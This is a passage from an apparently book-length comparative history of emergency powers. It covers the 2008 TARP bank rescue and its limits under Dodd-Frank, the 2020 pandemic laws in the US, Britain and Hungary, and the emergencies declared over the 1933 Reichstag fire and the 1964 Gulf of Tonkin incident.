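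The tax breaks had little to do with banks. Besides larger items, they covered motor-racing tracks, rum from Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, and wooden arrows for children. The House Rules Committee rejected, by eight votes to four, a broader amendment that would have removed those provisions. Like the disaster spending that Bogie criticised, the tax breaks already had supporters and needed a bill that was certain to advance.

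### From mortgage assets to bank shares and carmakers

The law did not calm the markets. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 18 percent in the week after it passed, and several European governments had to take over failing banks. The Treasury also found mortgage assets hard to buy, because there were more than 20,000 different securities, each backed by its own pool of loans. Advisers expected that even small test auctions would have to wait until December.

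Buying shares in banks was quicker than buying their bad assets, and each dollar had a larger effect. A dollar spent on bad assets removes a dollar of them, whereas a dollar of new capital supports between $8 and $12 of lending, by the estimate of Jester and colleagues. On 13 October Paulson presented the heads of the largest banks with a plan to invest $250 billion, and he announced it publicly the next day. The Treasury had no legal power to make a bank take the money, so it offered generous terms. It took non-voting shares, let the banks keep paying dividends to their other shareholders, and asked for a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. The investor Warren Buffett had got 10 percent from Goldman Sachs three weeks earlier. On 12 November Paulson said that he would not buy mortgage assets. The Treasury eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according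 to Brookings (2018).

Whether the Treasury misled Congress depends on the date in question. Swagel insists that Paulson meant to buy mortgage assets when he made the request on 18 September, and the narrow wording of the first draft supports him. But Jester and colleagues write that between the two House votes they and Bernanke told Paulson that the banks would most likely need capital, and that Paulson agreed and told the president so. They had doubted the asset plan from the start and had wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. So by 3 October the people who had asked for the law expected to use it to put capital into banks, which Swagel believes Congress would never have approved. Anyone who read the bill's definitions could see that it allowed this, but the administration had not argued for the bill on those grounds.

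The administration stretched the text further to rescue the carmakers. In December the White House asked Congress for a separate rescue law, which passed the House but not the Senate. Within days the administration lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from TARP. It relied on the bank rescue law's definition of a financial institution, which covered "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks, brokers and insurers. As with military force after 2001, the executive used an emergency law to claim a power that Congress had declined to give it directly.

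### Section 13(3) and the Exchange Stabilization Fund

While Congress argued over $700 billion, the Fed and the Treasury committed comparable sums without a vote. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, allowed the Fed to lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower could not get credit elsewhere and offered adequate security. The Fed used this power for Bear Stearns and then for AIG, whose loan took about a day to arrange. It later used the same power to support whole markets, including commercial paper.

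The extent of this power was open to interpretation. Paulson and Bernanke said they had no authority to save Lehman, because it was insolvent. Swagel, who defends them, concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against the assets Lehman had not yet pledged to others, essentially as it did for AIG. He thinks this would have allowed time for a more orderly failure but would not have saved the firm.

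The Treasury already controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to defend the value of the dollar abroad. On 19 September 2008, the Treasury pledged up to $50 billion from it to guarantee money market funds. Wallach calls this legally questionable because the guarantee had little to do with exchange rates. It helped stop the run on the money market funds, and the Treasury never had to pay out. Only two days earlier, Paulson had told his staff that he wanted explicit approval from Congress for a large intervention and would not look for loopholes in existing laws. The rescue law barred the Treasury from using the stabilization fund for such guarantees again.

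Finally, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, used emergency authority to guarantee new bank debt. Posner and Vermeule put the FDIC's potential liability at more than $1 trillion. It is hard to judge what TARP achieved because banks were receiving several kinds of help at once.

### What happened to the money

The Treasury paid out about $443 billion of the $700 billion. It invested about $245 billion in banks and got back about $275 billion. It lost about $12 billion on the carmakers and about $15 billion of the TARP money it put into AIG. It also spent about $31 billion on housing programmes, from which it never expected repayment. Over its lifetime, the programme cost about $31 billion, a small fraction of what the public had feared in 2008.

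The Treasury appears to have overpaid for the bank shares, even though it later made a cash profit on them. The Congressional Oversight Panel, a body set up by the Act, estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and warrants worth about $176 billion at the time. The banks' later recovery covered the difference, but taxpayers had taken a large risk for a modest return. In April 2009, six months after the law passed, the panel was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2009).

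In October 2009 the special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, reported that officials had called the first nine banks healthy when announcing the investments, despite private worries about some of them. He warned that such statements damaged public trust. A month later he criticised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for paying AIG's trading partners, many of them large banks, the full value of their contracts after only a brief attempt to negotiate discounts. His office's fraud investigations eventually led to several hundred convictions, but neither these nor his reports reversed the payments, which had already been made.

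### The limits in the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress cut back the Treasury's powers in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, less than two years after the rescue. It reduced TARP from $700 billion to $475 billion. The amended *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* also prevents the Treasury from starting any programme after 25 June 2010 or lending out repaid money again. The Treasury had already used its right to extend TARP beyond 2009, and its authority to make new commitments ended in October 2010.

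Dodd-Frank made lasting changes to regulators' standing powers. Under section 13(3), the Fed may now lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and it needs the Treasury secretary's approval. It may not design a programme to save one company or lend to an insolvent one, which rules out another loan like the one to AIG. The FDIC needs Congress's approval to set up another general guarantee of bank debt. In exchange, the law gave regulators a procedure for winding up a large financial company outside ordinary bankruptcy.

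These limits narrowed the powers, but they could still be used quickly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the authorities took one weekend to protect all its depositors and open a new lending programme for banks. The Fed created the programme under section 13(3), backed by $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

### Banks first, households later

A poll that Wallach cites found that 60 percent of Americans disapproved of the aid to banks and 32 percent approved in early 2010, when TARP was already recovering much of its money. Public anger peaked in March 2009, when AIG paid bonuses to staff of the division that had ruined it. Congress had tightened the pay limits a month earlier but exempted existing contracts. The House voted to tax such bonuses at 90 percent, with 328 members in favour, but the Senate dropped the idea. Resentment of the rescues fed the Tea Party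 on the right and later Occupy Wall Street on the left.

Defenders of the rescue argue that a collapse would have hurt households most of all. Timothy Geithner, who helped run the rescue at the New York Fed and then succeeded Paulson, argued that in a financial crisis the measures that feel fair are the opposite of those that lead to a fair result. On this view, help for homeowners could wait because it would have diverted money and staff from stopping the panic. The banking system did survive, and most of the money came back. It is harder to establish what would have happened without TARP. Swagel considers whether the Fed and the Treasury could have managed with their existing powers, but thinks credit would have frozen anyway, perhaps sooner. He also suspects that the alarming terms officials had to use to persuade Congress made Americans cut their spending, which deepened the recession.

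The critics' best evidence is the record on mortgages. The main relief programme promised three million permanent reductions in mortgage payments and had delivered about 230,000 after a year. Part of the difficulty was that investors owned many of the loans through complicated securities, and many voters hated the idea of paying for a neighbour's reckless borrowing. But the switch to bank shares had also removed a legal protection for homeowners. The Act required the Treasury to help them to the extent that it acquired their mortgages, and the Treasury had decided not to buy any.

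## Emergency laws in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic

The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Within 19 days the United States, Britain and Hungary had each passed a major emergency law. The American CARES Act was mainly a spending package of about $2.2 trillion. The British Coronavirus Act changed the rules for schools, courts, hospitals and other public services for up to two years. Hungary's law let the government override statutes by decree for as long as it kept a "state of danger" in force.

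11 March is only a convenient date to count from, since a pandemic does not begin on one day. The threat was easy to verify because hospitals in northern Italy were already overflowing, but nobody could yet say how many people would die in a given country or which measures would help. Hungary had 447 confirmed cases and 15 deaths when its emergency law passed, according to PBS.

| | CARES Act | Coronavirus Act | Hungary's Act XII |
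|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 19 March | 19 March | 20 March |
| Signed | 27 March | 25 March | 30 March |
| Final votes | Senate 96–0, House by voice vote | No recorded vote in either house | 137–53 |
| Main grant | About $2.2 trillion, including a $500 billion corporate lending fund | Temporary powers over public services, gatherings and infectious people | Decrees that override acts of parliament |
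| Time limit | New Treasury loans until the end of 2020 | Two years for most powers | None |
| Review | Three new oversight bodies | A Commons vote every six months | Parliament could withdraw its consent |

### How Senate Democrats changed the CARES Act

The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, first asked bipartisan groups of senators for proposals. When Republicans objected to some of the Democrats' demands, he brought up a bill containing only his own party's priorities and dared the Democrats to vote against it. Republicans held 53 seats but needed 60 votes to take up the bill, and the Democrats blocked it on 22 March and again on 23 March.

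Democrats objected most to a $500 billion fund for lending to companies, which they called a slush fund. More than $400 billion of it was to support emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, and the rest was for airlines and other particular industries. Good Authority's *Congress moved quickly on the massive emergency spending bill* (2020) compares the proposal to Henry Paulson's three-page request of 2008, because it would have given the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, almost complete control with little disclosure. The Treasury could have kept the names of borrowers secret for six months. Mnuchin begged senators not to call the fund a bailout.

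Two days after the second vote, the Senate passed a revised bill unanimously. The fund was the same size, but the Treasury now had to publish its loans within days. Companies controlled by the president, members of Congress or their close relatives could not borrow from it, and borrowers faced limits on executive pay and on buying back their own shares. The new terms also created three oversight bodies, two of them modelled on those of the 2008 bank rescue:

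- a special inspector general in the Treasury, who would audit and investigate the lending
- a five-member commission, appointed by the leaders of Congress, to report on the fund
- a committee of existing inspectors general, to oversee pandemic spending across the government.

As in 2008, the Senate put its text into a bill that had started in the House, this time an old one on health insurance taxes. When the House took it up on 27 March, Representative Thomas Massie demanded a recorded vote, and members had to return to Washington to form a quorum. They passed the bill by voice vote anyway, and President Trump signed it that day.

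Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies Congress, told Brookings that fear of blame did more than statesmanship to get the bill passed. That fear would normally weaken a minority that blocks a rescue, but the Democrats blocked this one for only three days, and some of their demands, including the oversight rules, also appealed to Republicans. Four Republican senators who thought the unemployment benefits too generous had much less influence. McConnell gave them a vote on an amendment, but under rules that almost guaranteed its defeat.

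### The watchdogs and the fraud

The law's oversight arrangements had problems from the start. When Trump signed the law, he objected to a clause that required the special inspector general to tell Congress if officials withheld information, and said he would not allow such reports without presidential supervision. On 30 March the inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Pentagon, to lead their committee. A week later Trump gave the Pentagon post to someone else, which made Fine ineligible for the committee. Trump's choice for special inspector general, Brian Miller, came from the White House counsel's office and started in June. The congressional commission never had a chair because the party leaders could not agree on one. Binder described the commission in its first weeks as a lone member sending letters to the Fed and the Treasury. She also noted that the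 new law allowed more waivers of its lending conditions than the 2008 law had.

The corporate fund was a smaller problem than the Democrats had feared. Companies could borrow from private investors again once the Fed promised to support the market, and in December 2020 Congress took back $429 billion that the Treasury had not used.

The large losses came from small-business loans and unemployment benefits. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated that more than $200 billion of the agency's roughly $1.2 trillion in pandemic aid went to potentially fraudulent applicants. The SBA disputed this and put likely fraud at about $36 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, estimated fraud in unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of what the states paid out. These estimates include money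 from later laws, but the rules of March 2020 had made fraud easy. Applicants certified their own eligibility, and for one of the two main loan programmes the CARES Act barred the SBA from requiring tax transcripts until Congress lifted the ban in December 2020.

Some of this resulted from the need for speed. Many small firms could not have survived more than two or three months without revenue, and state unemployment offices had to handle millions of claims on old computers. But checking tax records would not have delayed payments for long. The negotiators had concentrated on preventing favours to large companies, the scandal they remembered from 2008, and had given less thought to how the government would pay millions of strangers quickly.

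### The Justice Department's request

While the Senate was negotiating, the Justice Department sent Congress proposals on the courts, which Politico revealed on 21 March. One would have let the attorney general ask the chief judge of any federal district court to pause proceedings whenever a disaster, civil disobedience or another emergency had fully or partly closed the court. The pause could cover every stage of a case, from before arrest until after trial. Defence lawyers pointed out that the government might then hold people it arrested for as long as the emergency lasted, without bringing them before a judge. The power would also have applied to future emergencies.

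The department replied that Congress had asked for suggestions and that the proposals would give powers to judges, not to the executive. The reply satisfied neither party. Mike Lee, a conservative Republican senator, wrote that the idea would pass only over his dead body.

Congress passed a far narrower measure in the CARES Act. It let federal courts hold certain criminal hearings by video or telephone, usually with the defendant's consent, until 30 days after the national emergency ended. The request resembles the 2001 attempt to get the power to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, which Congress also cut back. This request became public within days, and legislators could drop it without losing what most of them wanted from the bill.

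### Britain's two-year act and its older lockdown law

The British government introduced its bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, eight days after the WHO's announcement. Officials started from a bill for an influenza outbreak that they had drafted after a pandemic exercise in 2016. The new bill let retired doctors and nurses register again quickly and allowed courts to hold more hearings by video. It also contained more intrusive measures, such as the power to detain people who might be infectious and a provision that would have let one doctor rather than two approve detention under mental health law. Ministers never brought the mental health provision into force in England.

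The House of Commons took the UK's Coronavirus Bill through every stage on 23 March 2020, and the Lords finished it on 25 March. As introduced, most of the bill would have expired after two years, with no regular vote on ending it sooner. MPs from several parties asked for such a vote, and the government added one during the Commons debate. The Commons would have to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. If MPs voted against keeping them, ministers would have 21 days to end them.

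MPs voted to keep the powers by 330–24 in September 2020 and by 484–76 in March 2021, then agreed to keep them again in October 2021 without a recorded vote. Ministers could drop individual powers, and dropped a number of them early, but MPs could only accept or reject the whole package after a short debate. Rejecting it would also have ended measures that almost everyone supported. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022. The government extended a few for six months, and Parliament made some of the rules on remote hearings permanent in another law.

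The votes gave MPs limited control over the lockdown, because ministers made most lockdown rules in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act. Parliament had amended the 1984 Act in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, to let ministers restrict gatherings, businesses and people's movements across the country. In urgent cases, the rules took effect at once but lapsed after 28 days, excluding recess, unless Parliament approved them.

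On the evening of 23 March, Boris Johnson told the country to stay at home. The regulations that made this a legal duty came into force on 26 March, the day after Parliament left for Easter. The Commons did not debate them until 4 May, by which time ministers had amended them. MPs could approve or reject the regulations but not change them. The government thus already had an emergency power that was faster to use and, for this purpose, wider than any in the new Coronavirus Act. Some police officers and prosecutors confused the regulations with the Act. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first cases, it found that all 44 charges under the Act were mistaken.

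### Hungary's decree power

Hungary's government already had emergency powers when it went to parliament. On 11 March it had declared a state of danger under a constitutional clause covering natural disasters and industrial accidents. The declaration let it issue decrees on a fixed list of subjects, and each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended it.

The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) removed both limits. It let the government depart from any statute as far as was necessary and proportionate for fighting the epidemic. It also extended all the government's decrees, including those not yet written, until the end of the state of danger, which under the constitution only the government could end. Index's *Hungarian Coronavirus Act passes, granting Viktor Orbán unprecedented emergency powers* (2020) reported that the Act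 also suspended by-elections and referendums and created an offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, of spreading falsehoods or distorted facts that could hinder the response.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had wanted to pass the bill on 23 March, before the first decrees lapsed. That required an exception to the house rules, which needed the support of four-fifths of the members. The opposition refused because the bill had no sunset clause, according to the Budapest Business Journal. A week later Fidesz and its allies passed the bill with the two-thirds majority they already had. The opposition could therefore delay the bill by only a week, whereas Senate Democrats could block the CARES Act until Republicans made concessions.

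The government argued that the epidemic might prevent parliament from meeting, and that parliament could withdraw its consent at any time. The Act does allow this withdrawal, but a majority loyal to Orbán was unlikely to use it. Parliament kept meeting throughout and passed several laws unrelated to the virus.

On 16 June 2020 Hungary's parliament voted to end the emergency. Tanacs and Huet (2020) reported in *Hungary ends emergency powers* that critics remained suspicious. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group, explains why in a timeline. The state of danger ended on 18 June and more than 150 decrees lapsed, but on the same day a law of over 400 sections came into force that copied the wide decree power almost word for word into the permanent law on disasters. The government would now have that power automatically whenever it declared a state of danger. The new law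 also expanded a separate "state of medical crisis", which the government could extend every six months without parliament's approval.

A second state of danger began in November 2020. This time parliament's authorisation had the sunset clause that the opposition had demanded in March, set at 90 days. The clause made little difference, because when the authorisation expired on 8 February 2021, the government ended the state of danger, declared another that same day and put 70 decrees back into force. Parliament passed a new authorisation two weeks later and extended it three times, until the end of May 2022.

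By May 2022 most pandemic restrictions on daily life in Hungary had gone, but Russia had invaded Ukraine. That month parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and the government declared one the same day. Under rules that took effect that November, a declaration initially lasted 30 days. Parliament had to authorise each extension, which could last up to 180 days, but there was no limit on the number of extensions. In *Government by Decree*, Horváth (2026) found that the official reasons for the last three extensions he examined were worded almost identically.

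Horváth also catalogued the 1,081 emergency decrees that the government issued between March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 455 overrode parts of acts of parliament, affecting 224 different acts in all, most often the one on electricity. He judged that more than a hundred decrees, about a tenth of the total, had no discernible connection with the pandemic or the war. The government relied on emergency decrees less as each crisis eased. They made up more than half of all its decrees in the first wave and under a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. But it kept the power available throughout, including for purposes that ordinary legislation could have served.

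Hungary's courts rarely intervened. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), the Constitutional Court considered 24 cases about emergency decrees in 2025 and decided none on its merits, usually because the government had repealed the decree before the judges reached it. In February 2026 the government issued a decree stopping pending lawsuits over a levy on local councils, including one by the city of Budapest, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called a symptom of a wider problem. The Constitutional Court annulled the decree's provisions on the courts, but only on 6 May, after Orbán had lost an election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party.

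About 160 decrees would lapse at once when Hungary's state of danger ended, so Magyar, who had won the election, asked the outgoing government to extend it to 31 May, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The government refused. At its first sitting on 9 May, the new parliament therefore turned the emergency decrees into ordinary law, including subsidised fuel prices and a cap on retailers' profit margins. The state of danger expired on 13 May 2026, but some of its measures stayed in force under a government that had opposed it. This is a mild case of the ratchet effect, the claim that powers gained in a crisis never fully shrink back.

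Hungary has had a separate state of crisis over migration in force since March 2016. In September 2026 the new government extended it to the end of the year, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it do not exist.

### Pandemic emergencies and democratic decline

Horváth notes that Ukraine was the only European country besides Hungary to keep up a comparable emergency for more than five years. The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Gothenburg that scores political systems, examined the emergency measures of 144 countries in 2020. It looked for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, such as measures without a time limit, abusive enforcement, restrictions on the media and limits on the legislature. It found major violations in nine democracies, moderate ones in another 23, and major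 or moderate ones in 55 autocracies.

V-Dem concluded that most democracies had acted responsibly and that the immediate effect on their democracy scores was small. It had already reclassified Hungary as an autocracy before the pandemic, so the Hungarian law does not affect these figures for democracies. A related paper, *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell et al., 2021), found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. Particular measures may still have saved lives in some places, but this finding weakens the argument that governments had to break the standards to control the virus.

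In *The bound executive* (2021), Ginsburg and Versteeg also surveyed pandemic responses around the world and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders. Their results challenge the common view that everyone else must defer to the executive in an emergency.

Evidence from before the pandemic is less reassuring. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 percent more likely under a state of emergency. The crises themselves may explain part of that association, or leaders who already wanted more power may have declared emergencies to get it. Hungary fits the second explanation well, since Orbán had held a two-thirds majority for most of the previous decade and had already used it to rewrite the constitution.

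### American court rulings on evictions, vaccines and student loans

In the United States, the largest disputes over pandemic powers concerned older statutes that the executive used more broadly than before, after Congress stopped acting. The CARES Act banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support. After that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a much broader one in September 2020. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it take measures such as fumigation to stop disease from spreading between states. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the agency then renewed it on its own authority.

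In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the fifth vote, thought the ban was unlawful but wanted to let it expire at the end of July, and wrote that any further extension would need a new law. Congress did not pass one, but the Biden administration issued a slightly narrower ban, which the Court blocked on 26 August, six to three. By then the CDC's bans had lasted almost a year.

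The Court acted faster on vaccination. In November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency ordered employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or weekly tests. The order would have affected about 84 million workers and relied on the agency's power to issue emergency standards against grave dangers at work. In January 2022, before the agency had begun to enforce the main requirements, the Court blocked the order by six to three, reasoning that COVID-19 was a general risk of daily life rather than a specifically occupational one. On the same day it allowed, by five to four, a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal funds. The majority thought the rule fell within the government's legal power to attach conditions to those funds to protect patients' health and safety.

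The most expensive case relied on a law written for the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The HEROES Act of 2003 allows the education secretary to "waive or modify" the rules on student aid so that a war or national emergency does not leave borrowers worse off on their loans. Congress had soldiers in mind, though the text covers anyone affected by a national emergency. Congress removed the act's sunset clause in 2007. In August 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would use the act to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. The plan covered about 43 million people and $430 billion of debt.

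On 30 June 2023, the Court struck down the plan by six votes to three in *Biden v. Nebraska*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that to "modify" a rule means to change it modestly, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to authorise cancellation on such a scale. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had deliberately granted a broad power because it could not know what the next emergency would require. The ruling came before the government had cancelled any debt under the plan. It did not affect the pause on loan payments, which two administrations had kept in place since March 2020, mostly under the same act. Congress ended the pause that summer through a law on the federal debt limit.

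## Emergencies declared on false or doubtful grounds: Berlin 1933, the Gulf of Tonkin 1964, Seoul 2024

The attacks of 2001, the failure of Lehman Brothers and the coronavirus were real, however governments responded to them. In Berlin in 1933, the government claimed that a fire was the start of a communist uprising, but no uprising followed. In 1964, Congress authorised force in Vietnam after a reported naval attack that had not happened. In Seoul in 2024, the president declared martial law against a threat that South Korea's Constitutional Court later found did not exist.

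| | Berlin 1933 | Gulf of Tonkin 1964 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed threat | A communist uprising | A second attack on American ships | "Anti-state forces" in the legislature |
| Decision | A decree suspending civil rights | Air strikes, then a resolution allowing war | Martial law |
| Decision time | Less than a day | Hours for the strikes, three days for the resolution | No single event to count from |
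| Legislature | Dissolved until an election | Sitting, and almost unanimous in support | Sitting, with an opposition majority |
| End of the power | 1945 | January 1971 | About six hours later |

### The Reichstag fire and the decree of the next day

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet where conservatives outnumbered Nazis. Two days later President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, the national parliament, ahead of an election on 5 March. On the evening of 27 February, fire destroyed the Reichstag's debating chamber. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch bricklayer and former communist, inside the building. He confessed and insisted he had acted alone, to rouse German workers against the new government.

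Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi who controlled the Prussian police, reached the burning Reichstag before Hitler and declared that the communists had begun their uprising. Rudolf Diels, the head of the Prussian political police, later recalled telling Hitler that one madman had set the fire. He wrote that Hitler would not listen and shouted that every communist official must be shot. No uprising followed, and Göring never published the plans for one that he said police had found in a raid on the communists' Berlin headquarters a few days before the fire.

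Hardly anyone outside the government could check these claims in time. The investigators answered to Göring, who also shut down the communist press and suspended the social democratic papers. The first public examination of the evidence was a trial in Leipzig that began in September. The verdict came in December, when the emergency decree had been in force for ten months. The judges convicted van der Lubbe, whom the government beheaded in January, and acquitted the leader of the communist deputies and three Bulgarian communists for lack of evidence.

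The cabinet discussed a draft of that decree the morning after the fire, and Hindenburg signed it the same day. He used Article 48 of the constitution, a standing emergency power that let the president suspend certain basic rights if public order was in serious danger. The decree suspended seven articles "until further notice", including those protecting personal liberty, the home, private letters, the press, meetings and associations. It also let the national government take over the powers of any German state that failed to keep order. Earlier emergency decrees had often guaranteed prisoners a prompt hearing before a judge, but this one did not. The preamble referred to communist violence, but the police could use the decree against anybody.

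Article 48 required the president to cancel an emergency measure if a simple majority of the Reichstag demanded it, but there was no Reichstag until after the election.

### What was already weak before the fire

No German government since 1930 had commanded a stable majority, so chancellors had governed for years through emergency decrees signed by President Hindenburg. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued some sixty emergency decrees. That July, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to depose the elected government of Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of the country's people. This put the largest police force in Germany under national control, and Göring took it over six months later.

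In their first four weeks in government, the Nazis had further weakened legal protections for their opponents. A decree of 4 February let the authorities ban newspapers and public meetings. Göring told the Prussian police to shoot political opponents if necessary and promised to protect officers who did. On 22 February he enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the Nazi paramilitaries, the SA and SS. When the Reichstag fire broke out, the government already had the legal means to rule by decree, a president willing to sign the decrees and men willing to make the arrests.

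### Who set the fire

For years after the war, most people assumed that the Nazis had burned the Reichstag themselves. Fritz Tobias, an official in Lower Saxony who studied the case in his spare time, argued in a series of magazine articles and then in a 1962 book that van der Lubbe had told the truth. Two days before the fire, van der Lubbe had tried to burn down three other public buildings in Berlin, and he described his route through the Reichstag to the police in detail. The historian Hans Mommsen checked Tobias's work and supported it, and Tobias's account became the usual view.

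Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the question in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014), arguing that a group of SA men probably helped van der Lubbe. Fire experts at the 1933 trial had doubted that one man with firelighters and very poor eyesight could set a large chamber ablaze in minutes. Hett also argued that Tobias had relied too much on former police officers who had served the Nazis and had their own reputations to protect. In 2019 German newspapers published a 1955 sworn statement by Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, who said that his unit had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and smelled burning when they arrived. Richard Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, was not persuaded by Hett's book, and a statement made 22 years after the fire is not strong evidence. Nobody has found an order for the fire or a reliable witness to any planning.

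The Nazis created the emergency if the SA set the fire, and exploited it if van der Lubbe acted alone. The distinction matters for judging how often leaders fake emergencies, but it made little difference to what happened next. Either way, the conservative ministers and Hindenburg would have seen the same burned building and heard the same story from the government. The decree also didn't require anyone to prove a link between the arsonist and the people the police arrested.

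### From the decree to the Enabling Act

The police began arresting communists on the night of the fire, before the decree existed, and detained thousands over the following days. By April they were holding about 25,000 people in Prussia without charge. The Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote on 5 March and needed their conservative allies for a majority. In the days after the election, the government used the decree's clause on the states to take over those the Nazis did not yet control, including Bavaria.

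Hitler then asked the new Reichstag for an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. He had already raised the idea with Hindenburg in November 1932, before he held any office. Because the act altered the constitution, it needed a two-thirds majority of the deputies present.

The Reichstag met on 23 March in an opera house, with SA and SS men in the corridors and around the walls. All 81 communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and so were some of the 26 missing social democrats. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the social democrats against. It would still have narrowly reached the required two-thirds if every absent communist and social democrat had been there to vote no. Hitler needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, whose leaders accepted his promises to respect the churches and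 the courts, and feared what would happen to their members if they refused.

The act was due to expire after four years. Long before then, the government had banned every party except the Nazis, and an all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The fire decree had no end date, and the secret police relied on it until the regime fell. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, called the decree the constitutional charter of the Third Reich.

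### Two nights in the Gulf of Tonkin

On the afternoon of 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox, which was collecting radio and radar signals off the coast of North Vietnam. The Maddox fired the first shots, as warnings. Its guns and American aircraft damaged the boats and killed several of their crew, while one bullet hit the ship. A few nights earlier, South Vietnamese commandos had shelled two North Vietnamese islands in a secret campaign that the Pentagon helped run, and the North Vietnamese probably thought the Maddox was part of it. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, to join the Maddox.

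On the night of 4 August, in bad weather and almost total darkness, the crews of the two ships reported another attack. They counted more than 20 torpedoes by sonar and fired at radar contacts for hours. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low over the ships, saw no boats.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, had doubts almost at once. In a message that reached his superiors early that afternoon, Washington time, he said that many of the contacts and torpedoes seemed doubtful, blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. His later messages were more confident that the first part of the ambush had been genuine. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, spent part of the afternoon asking admirals for confirmation and concluded that he had enough. At 11:36 that evening Johnson told the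 country on television that American aircraft were on their way to bomb North Vietnam.

Intercepted North Vietnamese messages did the most to convince McNamara that the attack had happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, reexamined the originals for a 2001 article in the agency's classified journal and concluded that no attack had taken place that night. He concluded that the supposed attackers had been recovering boats damaged on 2 August. He found that the agency had left nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its reports on the incident, and that some of what it did include was wrong. In one message, the loss of two comrades had become the loss of two ships. Hanyok thought that analysts had made an honest mistake and then hidden it, and he found no sign that politicians had asked them to hide it. The agency declassified his article in 2005.

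### The resolution of 7 August

In late May 1964 William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, drafted a resolution that would let the president use force in Southeast Asia. Officials put it aside in June because Johnson was trying to get the Civil Rights Act through the Senate, faced an election in November, and would have found it hard to justify the resolution to Congress without some new event. He asked for a resolution within hours of the reported attack and sent it to Congress on 5 August. The administration had prepared the measure before the crisis, and readers of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971, took this as evidence of a plot. Bundy denied that. The earlier draft does not show that anyone invented the attack, and Johnson had not used a real attack two days earlier to seek a resolution.

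The House debated the Gulf of Tonkin resolution for 40 minutes and passed it 416–0 on 7 August. The Senate took under nine hours over two days and passed it 88–2. The resolution approved "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. It also let the president use armed force, as he determined, to help South Vietnam and other states under an American-led defence treaty. The AUMF of 2001 used much the same words to leave the choice of enemy to the president.

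Members of Congress could not see the ships' cables or the intercepts. They relied on McNamara, who told a closed hearing on 6 August that the Navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese raids and had not known of them. Senator Wayne Morse, who had received a tip from the Pentagon, urged his colleagues to ask for the ships' logs, but they did not. He and Ernest Gruening of Alaska were the only two members to vote against the resolution.

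Other senators worried about the wording, and Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed an amendment saying that Congress wanted no wider war. J. William Fulbright, who was managing the resolution, answered that this was already the president's policy and that an amendment would only cause delay because the House would have to vote again. Nelson did not insist, so the Senate's only record of a limit was Fulbright's account of Johnson's intentions, which Johnson was free to change. The United States had about 184,000 troops in Vietnam by the end of 1965 and more than 500,000 by 1968.

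Fulbright came to regret his role. In February 1968 his committee questioned McNamara again, this time with some of the cables, and made Herrick's doubts public. McNamara maintained that the attack had happened until 1995, when he changed his position after a North Vietnamese commander told him in Hanoi that it had not.

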